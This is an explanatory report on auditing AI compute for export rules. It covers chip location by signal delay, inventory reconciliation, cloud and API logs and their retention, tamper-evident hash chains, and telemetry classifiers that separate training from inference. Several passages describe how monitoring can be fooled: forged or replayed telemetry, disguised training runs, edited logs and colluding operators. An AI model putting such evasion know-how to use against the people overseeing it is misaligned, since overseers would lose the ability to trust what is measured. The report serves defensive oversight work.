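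Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. This is a small part of the total, since the company wrote in May that it had hundreds of thousands in its own cloud alone. The new requirement does not apply to American operators, including their data centres abroad. Fleet Intelligence also cannot count other companies' chips, such as Google's TPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) points out that Nvidia has not given a start date, listed the GPU models covered or explained what will happen to an operator that refuses.

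### Locating a chip by signal delay

An auditor can check a chip's location without relying on the operator's label by measuring how quickly the chip replies to a message. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server records the time taken. The signature shows which chip replied, and the response time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

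Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 km in both directions, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. In general,

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

The chip is usually much closer than this, because cables take indirect routes, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to produce a signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the bound unless the verifier can safely subtract it.

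An operator can delay a reply on purpose, but this only makes the location estimate less precise. Stretching the round trip from 10 to 30 milliseconds raises the chip's maximum possible distance from 1,000 km to 3,000 km. Delay cannot make the chip appear closer, because that would require a faster reply. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server by fibre, so it would fail an audit that requires a reply within 10 milliseconds.

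This reasoning depends on the speed the auditor assumes. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so if part of the route might not be fibre, a 10-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km. Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast connections can make a chip seem to be somewhere else. The risk is greatest when a verifier estimates distance from typical internet delays. Using the physical limit gives a larger search area but a safer conclusion, if the landmark server is honest and the chip's key has not been copied.

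*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that several landmarks locate a chip better than one, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Servers near borders are especially useful. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there can rule out a chip on the Chinese side only if the reply takes less than about 1.4 milliseconds. Voltgrid News reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to only about 20 miles (32 km), even in good conditions. It can therefore help establish which country a chip is in, but it cannot distinguish two neighbouring data centres. This matters for the remote-access rule, because the 12 million TPP limit applies to a data centre or a linked group of them.

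The method is cheap for a large fleet. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* estimates that it would take 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million. Engineers have demonstrated a basic version on H100s. GPS would be a poor substitute because its signals do not get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

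It is unclear how much of this Fleet Intelligence does. TRT World reported that, while Nvidia was developing its software, an official said it would estimate location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, said the estimate would be about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. But the user guide describes only zones that operators assign by hand. Before relying on a location from the service, an auditor should ask Nvidia whether it was measured or entered by the operator.

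A GPU that passes the identity and location checks is genuine, has the expected firmware and is roughly where the operator says it is. It could still be running any workload for any customer, including a company in Shenzhen that rents it over the internet.

### Chinese concerns about back doors

China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could act as back doors, hidden ways for the United States to get into secure systems. In August 2025, Nvidia said its chips do not have kill switches, which would let someone disable them remotely, and should not be required to have them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). In December 2025, Nvidia repeated that its GPUs have no kill switches or back doors, and added that they have no hardware tracking technology.

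A location check needs neither feature, as Transformer points out, because the chip only has to sign a reply. The check can also disclose very little information. In one version described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the chip measures the delay itself and reports only that it is in a permitted area.

Fleet Intelligence collects much more than that. It regularly sends an American company readings of how heavily each machine is working. Nvidia has published the agent's code, so customers can see what it collects. But most of the software inside the GPU remains closed, as Gu and colleagues found, and a foreign government cannot fully check Nvidia's assurances about it. Nvidia could also defend the service more easily when customers were free to refuse it. Critics of compulsory tracking argue that it will drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, which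 would leave American auditors with fewer chips to check.

### Chips that never report

Fleet Intelligence and landmark servers can check only chips that are switched on, connected and enrolled. A smuggler can leave a chip unenrolled, or divert it before anyone installs it. To find such chips, an auditor must compare the list of reporting chips with sales records and with what inspectors see.

Suppose suppliers' records show that an operator in Malaysia received 10,000 B200s. Fleet Intelligence lists 9,200, all of which pass, and inspectors find another 400 in storage or awaiting repair. The remaining 400 are only 4% of the delivery, but at 36,000 TPP each they total 14.4 million TPP, more than the limit in the remote-access rule. The operator may have sold them legally or returned them to the supplier, in which case it should have the paperwork. A dashboard showing that 100% of enrolled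 GPUs had passed would not have shown that these 400 were missing.

Current records are poorly suited to this comparison. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS has licence applications and export filings that show how many chips were shipped over time, but not how many are at a site now. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only companies in its "Data Center Validated End User" programme, which lets approved data centres receive chips without individual licences, must keep them and report twice a year. The monthly reports under the remote-access rule do not include serial numbers.

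Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, and checking each one's owner and location along the way. This would make it much harder to assemble a large cluster in secret. It would work best for new chips, because an auditor would have to reconstruct the history of the millions already in use, often from resellers abroad. Smugglers can also forge documents, and Avellar and Grunewald expect paper checks alone to work only against those of low to moderate sophistication.

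Inspecting declared buildings more often would not solve the problem of undeclared ones either. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the early 1990s partly because it relied on inspecting individual facilities. The agency then began to use a wider range of information about each country. Sales records can provide such information about AI chips. If an operator cannot account for 400 GPUs it bought, the auditor has a reason to look for an undeclared building.

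## Read the provider's records and test them

Once an auditor has accounted for the chips, they need to find out who used them and how. The operator already holds much of the evidence in records it keeps to bill customers, plan capacity and find faults. Heim and colleagues proposed that governments build on these records and give operators four roles in AI regulation.

As securers, operators would protect customers' model weights and data from theft. As record keepers, they would store basic information about how much computing power each customer uses. As verifiers, they would check who their customers are and whether the machines are doing what the customers declared. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

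Operators can only partly fill these roles. Heim and colleagues judge that operators' usual security measures stop opportunistic thieves but are almost certainly too weak to stop hackers working for a state. An operator also can't block a particular model on machines it rents out, because it doesn't see which model the tenant has loaded.

For an audit, the most important claim concerns verification. Heim and colleagues argue that an operator can learn the size and type of a job without reading the customer's code or data. Billing records are enough to set an upper limit on size:

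greatest possible computation = number of chips × peak speed × time.

A tenant that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days (2.59 million seconds) could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. Heim and colleagues also want operators to estimate the computing speed available to each customer, since a developer could train part of a model with one operator and finish it with another. The speed would still be unusually high, even though the total at each operator might look harmless.

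The type of job is harder to establish. Tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network suggest a large training run, but a few hundred could be running almost any kind of job. To tell which, the operator needs readings from the servers, such as those from the activity counters built into each chip. In six interviews, commercial operators told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect such readings to improve their services.

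### The layers of an operator's records

The contract and the bill record the customer's identity, the hardware and the hours of use. They are better evidence of how much the customer rented than of who the customer is. According to Heim and colleagues, a customer can falsify much of the information about itself but can hardly alter the hours on the bill.

Machine allocation records list which servers a customer held and when, details missing from a bill that gives only total chip-hours. A bill for 360,000 H100-hours in a 30-day month could mean 500 chips all month, which is below the 12 million TPP limit, or 1,000 chips for half the month, which is above it.

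A cloud's control plane carries out requests to create, change or delete resources, and its logs record who made each request and when. Auditors can use these logs to link accounts that look unrelated, for example if the same administrator starts machines for three supposedly separate companies.

Operators also meter the data that enters and leaves their networks. This is a poor measure of how much text a model produces, because text is compact. At about four bytes a token, a million replies of 500 tokens each come to 2 GB, while a model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 GB. An auditor is therefore more likely to notice a model being copied into the network than the text it produces. Auditors can also use records of traffic between servers, since servers that exchange a lot of data are probably working on the same job.

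The last layer, token counts for each request, exists only where the operator runs the model or the tenant chooses to share its own logs. The form of sale determines what the operator can see:

| Record | Bare machine | Virtual machine | Model behind an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and billing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine allocation | Yes, by server | Yes, by server or share of one | Yes, because the operator assigns the chips |
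| Control-plane logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network volumes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Readings from inside the accelerators | Difficult without the tenant's help | Possible through the hypervisor | Yes |
| Tokens per request | No | No | Yes |
| Prompts and replies | No | No, by design | The operator's software handles them, but its terms may limit storage and staff access |

Reading these records costs much less than installing new instruments. For bare-metal machines, however, the records don't show what the chips computed.

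### What the API vendors log

Ansari compared documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, and found that all four count the tokens in every request. They also count reasoning tokens and cached tokens separately. A model produces reasoning tokens while working through a problem, before its answer. Cached tokens are parts of a prompt whose KV cache the operator has kept from an earlier request, so the chips can skip prefill for them.

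An auditor who wants to compare tokens with chip-hours needs separate counts of cached prompt, uncached prompt, reasoning and answer tokens, not just the total. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 9,000 are in the cache, and the model produces 2,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer. Adding the prompt and the answer gives 10,300 tokens, but the chips carried out prefill for only 1,000 tokens and decode for 2,300.

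CloudTrail, AWS's audit logging service, records activity in a customer's account. The sample entry in AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* gives the account, user, time, region, model and caller's internet address. It has no token count, no text and nothing to identify a chip, so an auditor would have to match it with usage records to find out how much work the request involved.

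A customer's log can also be empty for an innocent reason. AWS offers two endpoints, or network addresses, for inference on Bedrock. CloudTrail records every inference call to the older one by default, but records calls to the newer one only if the customer turns this on and pays for it. Even when the customer has recorded those calls, a search for the older endpoint will not find them. An auditor should check the account's settings and ask AWS for the billing records before concluding that the account ran no inference.

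### Why a logged region does not identify a chip

Most API logs name a region, but Ansari cautions that such records show where the operator admitted and routed a request, not which hardware ran it.

Billing records can even show the wrong region. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports cross-region inference* (2024) explains that Bedrock can send a request to another region with spare capacity, but the customer pays according to the region where it made the request. Suppose a company sends a million requests through Tokyo and AWS runs 300,000 of them in Osaka. An auditor working from the bill would wrongly attribute those 300,000 to chips in Tokyo.

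A region can also refer to storage. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, a customer can store its content in Japan, Australia, Canada or several other places where OpenAI does not offer regional processing, so the model may run somewhere else. OpenAI offers both regional storage and regional processing only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates, and not for every model there.

Anthropic's field is more useful to an auditor because it is meant to show where inference ran. But Anthropic's *Data residency* lists only two values, "us" and "global", and a request set to "global" may run in any available location. Keeping inference in the United States costs 10% more on recent models, so an auditor can use an invoice to confirm which setting the customer chose, but not whether Anthropic followed it.

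None of this is precise enough to identify a data centre, which the remote-access rule requires. The operator's serving software has to send each request to a particular server, so more exact records should exist, at least briefly. An auditor would have to ask for those internal scheduling records, and would still have to trust the operator unless the hardware signed them.

### How long the records last

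Prompts and replies are usually gone long before an annual audit. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days in logs it uses to detect abuse. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets a default of not keeping them, except for the company's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic calls these Covered Models, and its *Covered Models* requires prompts and replies to be kept for at least 30 days. Google Cloud describes its several sets of rules in *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

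| Service | Prompts and replies kept | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Approved customers can have their content left out |
| Anthropic API, most models | Not kept by default | Up to 2 years if automated systems flag them; some features need storage |
| Anthropic Covered Models | At least 30 days | Some eligible customers have temporary permission for zero retention |
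| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts only, up to 90 days, if a classifier flags suspicious activity | Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from other companies | Up to 30 days | Some model makers allow zero retention for approved projects |

The terms can change within months. Ansari's copy of Google's documentation from May 2026 gave 60 days for the "Advanced AI" models, but Google had cut this to 30 by November. An auditor examining requests from that spring needs the terms that applied then.

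It may also be unclear who holds the text. Google Cloud requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 to share their retained data with Anthropic. Anthropic says this data stays within the cloud provider's environment. Both could be true if Anthropic can inspect the data without taking a copy, but an auditor should ask who holds the text before requesting it from either company.

"Zero retention" applies only to content. OpenAI classes billing information and usage statistics separately, as system data, so even after the text is gone, an auditor can still learn how many tokens a customer used. An auditor who visits once a year and finds 30 days of text logs can examine only about 8% of the year. The auditor would do better to take samples every month, or to agree with the operator beforehand on what to preserve.

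OpenAI and Anthropic can also make exceptions to zero retention. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it from a particular customer for certain models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer in writing, so a customer misusing a model would know that zero retention no longer applied.

### Making later changes visible

An operator under investigation has a reason to edit its logs. It can't easily do so unnoticed if each entry includes a hash of the one before. Writing H for the hash function, the hash of entry number n is

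h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1)).

Suppose entry 1 records that a tenant used 1,000 chips, and the operator later changes this to 500. The hash of entry 1 changes, so it no longer matches the copy stored in entry 2. If the operator corrects that copy, the hash of entry 2 changes too and no longer matches the copy in entry 3.

The chain alone does not stop an operator from rewriting the log, because the operator can easily recalculate every later hash. An outside party therefore has to save the latest hash at regular intervals as a checkpoint. A rewritten chain will not match the checkpoints. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so a year of hourly checkpoints takes up only about 280 kilobytes.

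AWS already offers something similar for CloudTrail. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describes an hourly digest file that contains a hash of each log file from that hour and the digital signature of the previous digest. A checker can work backwards from the most recent digest to find out whether anyone has changed or deleted a log file since CloudTrail delivered it, according to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*. The method works well against a tenant that tampers with its own logs. An auditor that distrusts AWS should collect the digests as AWS issues them, since AWS could otherwise replace them with a newly signed set.

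Hashes can also ease the conflict between auditing and deletion. If the log contains a hash of each prompt instead of the prompt itself, the operator can delete the text after 30 days without breaking the chain. If the customer later produces its own copy, the auditor can check it against the hash. The operator would need to add a secret random number to each prompt before hashing it, or someone could guess short prompts and check the guesses against the hashes.

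A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the operator wrote it. If the operator records 500 chips instead of 1,000, the chain preserves the false count. It also cannot reveal a job that the operator never logged. The operator can still rewrite recent entries until the next checkpoint, which is a reason to set checkpoints hourly rather than monthly.

An auditor can test the operator's log for missing entries by opening an ordinary customer account. It could send 200 requests, note the time of each, and then look for them in the log. If the operator leaves out 2% of requests at random, the chance that all 200 appear is 0.98^200, or less than 2%. The auditor can check the token counts and regions in the same way. This works only if the operator can't recognise the test account, and it can't detect missing entries for jobs that no outside customer ordered.

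### When the operator is its own customer

An operator has a better view of its tenants than any outsider could get, and it can compare a new customer with thousands of others. The bill is also fairly trustworthy, because a tenant would complain if the operator recorded too many hours and the operator would lose money if it recorded too few.

That check is missing when a company runs its own models on its own machines. The company writes the declaration, the allocation records and the usage logs itself, and nobody loses money if all three are wrong in the same way. An auditor who finds that they agree therefore can't conclude that they are accurate.

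Heim and colleagues argue that an operator and a developer with strong financial ties also have an unusual incentive to collude on false reports, since both profit from faster progress. Their examples in 2024 were Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. They would apply the rules even when a company describes its computing as internal. They also propose spot checks on operators, a register of chip sales, rules to keep operators sufficiently independent of their customers, and possibly licences for operators.

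Some records of in-house computing exist outside the company. When a developer sells its model through an API, each customer receives a token count with every reply and can keep it. Suppose a company declares that a hall of 10,000 chips spends 80% of its time serving customers and 20% on internal research. The auditor can ask a sample of customers for their token counts and compare them with the company's log. If they match, the auditor has reasonable evidence about the 80%. No customer has a record of the other 20%, which might include a model generating data to train its successor, so the auditor has to get evidence about it from the hardware or from someone else, such as the chip supplier or a whistleblower.

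Ansari's ratings reflect this dependence on the company. He rated token accounting against twelve kinds of adversary (four roles, each at three levels of capability). He found it adequate against three, partly adequate against one and inadequate against two; the other six did not apply. Monitoring by region did worse, with only two adequate ratings.

### Privacy and the case for aggregates

Monitoring inference is more intrusive than monitoring training because each request can reveal something about the person who made it. Businesses also object to monitoring. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that companies had difficulty using Anthropic's best models with sensitive information while the firm insisted on keeping their prompts. Anthropic has since temporarily allowed some of them zero retention, but its general 30-day retention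 rule still applies to these models.

Governments may also demand logs for purposes unrelated to AI safety, though they can only obtain logs the operator has kept. Heim and colleagues cite a US surveillance law under which the government ordered Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts in 2022, and a Chinese law that requires companies to assist with intelligence work. They warn that foreign customers might avoid operators in countries with an oversight scheme.

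They reply that regulators rarely need to see individual requests. An operator could report aggregate figures and provide details only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They add that European privacy law mainly protects people rather than companies, and that their scheme concerns a few very large customers. This second argument is convincing for training clusters but weaker for inference, because one large company's logs may contain conversations with millions of individuals.

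Aggregate records are enough for some checks but not others. A tenant's hourly chip count is enough to apply the 12 million TPP limit, and monthly token totals can help check whether the declared work would have kept the chips busy. Neither figure would show whether a recommender system was also doing other work, or whether someone was using a model to plan an attack. Anthropic keeps 30 days of text for its Covered Models because some misuse can be detected only across many requests.

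*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers a compromise in which automated software examines the traffic on a hosted model and keeps a log only when a very accurate classifier detects a particular kind of misuse. With 100 million requests a day, even a classifier that wrongly flags only one in 10,000 would keep 10,000 innocent conversations every day. When tenants run their own models on rented hardware, the operator cannot see the text, so this approach might need advances in confidential computing.

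The operator could instead look for unusual patterns in computing use, without reading any text. According to the same paper, this probably would not work reliably, because harmful use may not need enough extra inference to stand out. A company that asks a model to reason for hours about a legitimate engineering problem could also look much like a harmful user.

Another compromise leaves the logs with the customer. Google Cloud stores abuse-monitoring logs for its own designated frontier models inside the customer's environment, and its staff do not review them if the customer has a master agreement. Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. This protects customers from the vendor, but it could leave the evidence with the party under audit. Before relying on such logs, an auditor should find out whether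 the customer can delete or edit them, and whether anyone else holds checkpoints that would reveal any changes.

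## Tell inference from training with on-chip telemetry

When a tenant runs its own software, the operator's records do not show what the chips computed. Telemetry (readings such as power, temperature and memory use that a chip or server reports about itself) provides some evidence. Training and inference affect these readings differently, so software can usually distinguish the two if the readings are genuine.

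### Why training leaves a different trace

Inference consists of forward passes, in which tokens go through the model's layers in order and the last layer produces a prediction. Each training step begins with the same forward pass, then compares the prediction with the right answer. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The software adjusts the weights and starts the next step with new data.

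The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is roughly 4.2 × 10^11 operations per token instead of 1.4 × 10^11. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a developer can't avoid the extra energy use without giving up the weight updates. But an auditor can use the threefold difference directly only if they know how many tokens the chip processed. A power reading gives energy per second, and a fully loaded chip may draw similar power in training and inference while processing fewer tokens in training.

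Training also needs more memory. During inference, a chip holds the weights and the KV cache, while during training it holds the weights, the gradients from the backward pass, running averages that guide the weight updates, and intermediate results from the forward pass. A common set-up takes 16 bytes per weight, not counting the intermediate results. The 70-billion-weight model would then need 1,120 GB, the memory of 14 H100s with 80 GB each. For inference, its weights take up only 70 GB at one byte each.

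Training and inference also differ in their timing. A training run repeats nearly the same step thousands of times, and GPUs that train a model together exchange results at every step. The timing of inference depends on when requests arrive, and each request has two phases, prefill and decode. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power draw of an AMD GPU running a small Llama model. Prefill took about the first second and decode the next two, and their power patterns were visibly different. Batching requests from many users mixes the phases, which probably makes the pattern less clear.

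A snapshot of a chip's telemetry is not enough to separate training from inference, so a monitor has to look at how the readings change over time. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 and measured how many operations each performed per byte of memory traffic. For 101 of them (35%), the ratio was in the range typical of training. Prefill in some language models matched training almost exactly, while decode did not, because it spends so much of its time reading memory.

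### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier to detect whether a GPU is training a model. It uses nine counters that Nvidia GPUs report through NVML, the company's management library. The counters measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, the two clock speeds, and the data going to and from the rest of the server.

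Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides these counters, and reading them once a second does not measurably slow the work. At four bytes a reading, a hall of 10,000 GPUs would produce about 31 GB a day. The readings contain none of the tenant's code, weights or text.

The study covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and took about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 attempts to disguise it. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other workloads, such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

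The software divides each run into 30-second windows and calculates 166 features for each one, such as the average power, how much it varies, and whether it rises and falls in a regular cycle. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies each window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and together the trees give a probability that the GPU is training. Rahman and Tajdari tested the forest only on runs they had not used to build it.

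It classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of training windows as training (its recall) and mistook 3.06% of other windows for training (its false-positive rate). Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy, so a monitor could raise an alarm quickly.

The classifier also worked on GPU models it had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each of the nine. With undisguised work, accuracy was 100% on eight of the models and above 99% on the B200. The 98.2% figure is lower because it includes the disguised runs. Classifiers trained on just one GPU model did worse, and some trained on a consumer GPU were right less than half the time on data centre chips. A regulator would therefore need sample readings from a range of hardware, but not necessarily from every model it audits.

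Accuracy falls against some deliberately disguised training, so a job that passes the test could still be training.

Rahman and Tajdari did not test some conditions an auditor would meet in a cloud data centre. The most important omission for inference is a service handling many users at once, which is how companies sell most inference. No run used more than eight GPUs, and all the chips were Nvidia's. An auditor of Google's TPUs would have to find equivalent readings and train a new classifier.

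### Why most alarms may be false

In the study, 62% of the runs were training. An auditor would expect undeclared training to be much rarer, so a larger share of alarms would be false.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 jobs that tenants have declared as inference, and 100 of them are really training. If the study's error rates apply to whole jobs, the classifier catches 100 × 0.989, or about 99, of the training jobs. It also raises false alarms for 9,900 × 0.0306, or about 303, of the others. Of the 402 alarms, 99 are right, which is about one in four. The proportion depends heavily on how common undeclared training is:

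| Undeclared training jobs per 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

An operator that cut off every flagged tenant would therefore cut off about three innocent tenants for each guilty one. The classifier is more useful for deciding which jobs to examine. If each follow-up takes two hours, checking the 402 flagged jobs takes 804 hours, compared with 20,000 hours for all 10,000. Only about one of the 9,598 jobs that pass is training, assuming no tenant has disguised a training job.

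The follow-up can start with records the operator already has. Steady requests from outside users would support a declaration of inference, while constant heavy traffic among a large group of servers would count against it. A second check is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it confirmed 90% of the true alarms and only 5% of the false ones, about 89 true and 15 false alarms would remain, so roughly 85% of the remaining alarms would be right. Running the same classifier for another hour would help much less, because an inference job that resembles training will probably keep resembling it.

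The study's error rates are for 30-second windows, not whole jobs. A day contains 2,880 windows, so at 3.06% an inference job would set off an average of 88 false alarms a day. The operator could instead flag a job only when most of the windows in an hour look like training, which would remove scattered errors but not persistent ones. The operator would have to measure the error rate for whole jobs on its own traffic before relying on the figures in the table.

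It can also raise the classifier's probability threshold for an alarm, which reduces false alarms but misses more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company that wants to keep its customers would.

### Profiling counters

NVML readings are too coarse to show the individual steps of inference. Each power reading is an average over one second. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains that this is too long to pick out short periods of decode. If each decode step takes 21 milliseconds, as in the earlier example, one reading covers nearly 50 steps.

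Profiling tools give much more detail. They count the operations and memory accesses in each kernel, a small program that the GPU runs as one step of a larger job, so that programmers can find out why code is slow. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used these counts to check claims about models without access to their weights. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it identified families of inference workload with 87% to 93% accuracy.

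The counters can also roughly indicate a model's size, because the amount of arithmetic and memory traffic depends on the number of layers and their width. This could help a customer who pays for a large model and suspects that the operator is running a smaller, cheaper one. The project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes a test in which software searches for any model below the claimed minimum size that could have produced the same counts, and accepts the claim if it finds none. The tests used claims 25% above and below the true size, so for a model with 70 billion weights the software should accept a claim of "at least 52.5 billion" and reject "at least 87.5 billion". A similar test checks whether a model exceeds a maximum size.

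Collecting this much detail slows the work a great deal. Rahman and Tajdari put Wave's overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a job that normally takes one second would take 13 to 54 seconds. One reason is that the profiler has to run kernels several times to collect all its counts (*Omniwise*, 2025).

An operator could reduce the overhead by profiling only short samples. Profiling one second of normal work each hour would take up to 54 seconds, or about 1.5% of the chip's time. But the sample would not show what the chip did for the rest of the hour, and the counters are unavailable when confidential computing switches profiling off.

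New hardware could avoid much of the slowdown. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes adding monitoring circuits to the GPU that collect counts alongside the main computation without slowing it much. This would not help auditors monitor GPUs that operators have already installed.

### Logging which experts a model uses

Many large language models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain smaller networks called experts. A router sends each token to only a few of them. Different kinds of text tend to activate different experts, so a log of the experts each request used could reveal something about its content without recording the text.

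Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried an indirect version in *RouteScan*. They counted the GPU threads, or parallel strands of work, that each expert used during prefill, and trained a detector to recognise harmful prompts from those counts. They tested it on four open models, using harmful and harmless prompts with almost the same wording. The detector scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one in more than 91% of comparisons, even on collections of prompts it had not seen.

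That is a surprisingly strong result for a method that never reads the text, but rare events are a problem here too. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag 900 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones.

Lv and colleagues also checked how much private information the counts reveal. They tried to reconstruct artificial medical prompts from the counts and could not recover any exact names, dates or clinical values. However, the counts weakly indicated whether a prompt concerned cancer. An operator that shares the counts with an auditor would therefore disclose much less than the text, but still something about its users.

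### Which questions telemetry can answer

The evidence is much stronger for some of an auditor's questions than for others:

| Question | Evidence from telemetry |
|---|---|
| Is the GPU training a model? | Good for undisguised work on up to eight Nvidia GPUs |
| Roughly how large is the model? | Profiling counters can test a claimed minimum or maximum |
| Which model is it? | Rahman and Tajdari did not test this with the nine counters |
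| Who is using it? | None; the auditor needs account and allocation records |
| What are they using it for? | Expert activity may help to flag harmful prompts; the nine counters have not been shown to help |

Finer signals may eventually help to identify models. *PAGE404* (2026), a study of security weaknesses in shared GPUs, tried to use small delays in memory traffic to distinguish 20 known language models. Even if an auditor had such a method, it would not identify a model that a developer had kept secret, because it only matches jobs to a list of known models.

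The classifier is therefore most useful for legal rules that count only training computation. If it shows that a developer's chips spent only a tenth of their hours training, an auditor can lower the estimate of the maximum training computation they could have performed. It adds little to enforcement of the US remote-access rule, which counts both training and inference. It also cannot establish that chips qualify for that rule's exemption for recommender systems, because the exemption depends on the kind of inference they run.

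The classifier should also report inference when a model is generating text to train its successor. The auditor would need other evidence to find out where the text went.

### When the operator controls the readings

All these results assume that the readings are accurate. That assumption is often reasonable when an operator monitors a tenant on a virtual machine, but on a bare-metal machine the readings depend on the tenant's own software.

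An outside auditor has the same problem with the operator. A power reading passes through the driver, the management library and a monitoring program before it reaches the auditor, and all three run on a server the operator controls. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. The classifier would process false readings as if they were true, so its 98.2% accuracy offers no protection against them.

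Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs three safeguards against a dishonest operator. The monitor must read the counters by a route that the operator can't alter. The hardware must sign the readings and include a fresh random number, as in a GPU identity check. There must be proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is not a substitute, because Nvidia does not describe the tool's power or memory readings as signed.

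Monfared and colleagues' method does not depend on the counters. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. Some puzzles test the GPU's ordinary processing cores, and others test the specialised circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. If the GPU is busy with another job, it takes longer to answer. In their experiments, running a language model at the same time caused measurable delays, and larger models generally caused longer ones. But repeated puzzles use power and slow down legitimate work.

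Another of their probes tests whether something else is using the GPU's memory. The verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and later, at unpredictable times, asks for a calculation that uses all of it. If something else needed the space and the data moved to the server's main memory, the answer takes at least 350 milliseconds longer than if the data had stayed on the GPU. A 72-billion-weight model left too little room for the test data and caused a clear delay.

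This probe barely slows other work, but on an 80 GB chip it leaves only 20 GB for that work. An honest operator serving a model with 70 GB of weights could not pass, so the test suits chips that the operator has declared idle or lightly used. It also can't distinguish training from inference, because either can fill the memory. Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often their probes give false alarms or miss hidden work, and they describe the results as indications of use rather than proof.

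An auditor who distrusts the operator has no well-tested way to confirm that a chip is running inference, as declared, using only the GPU's own telemetry. The auditor can compare the GPU's readings with power measured outside the chip, provided the operator does not also control the external meter.

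## Measure power from outside the chip

A verifier who distrusts the operator's readings can bypass the operator's software by installing a sensor on a GPU's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could replay telemetry from an approved job while the GPU runs a different one. Faking the current in the cable is harder because the operator has to change the work itself, which usually slows it down.

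### How a current probe works

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that clips around a power cable without cutting into it. When the current in the cable changes, the magnetic field around it changes too, and this produces a voltage in the coil:

voltage = M × rate of change of current,

where M is a constant that depends on the coil. The probe's electronics add up the voltage over time to recover the current. A steady current produces no voltage, so this kind of probe cannot measure the total energy a GPU uses. It records fluctuations, from 34 to 30 million cycles a second, and their pattern depends on what the GPU is doing.

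### How the weight update gives training away

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded one Nvidia H200 running 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights each. They ran inference and three kinds of training on each model, plus 25 non-AI workloads (including idling), and repeated every workload ten times. This produced 930 five-second recordings.

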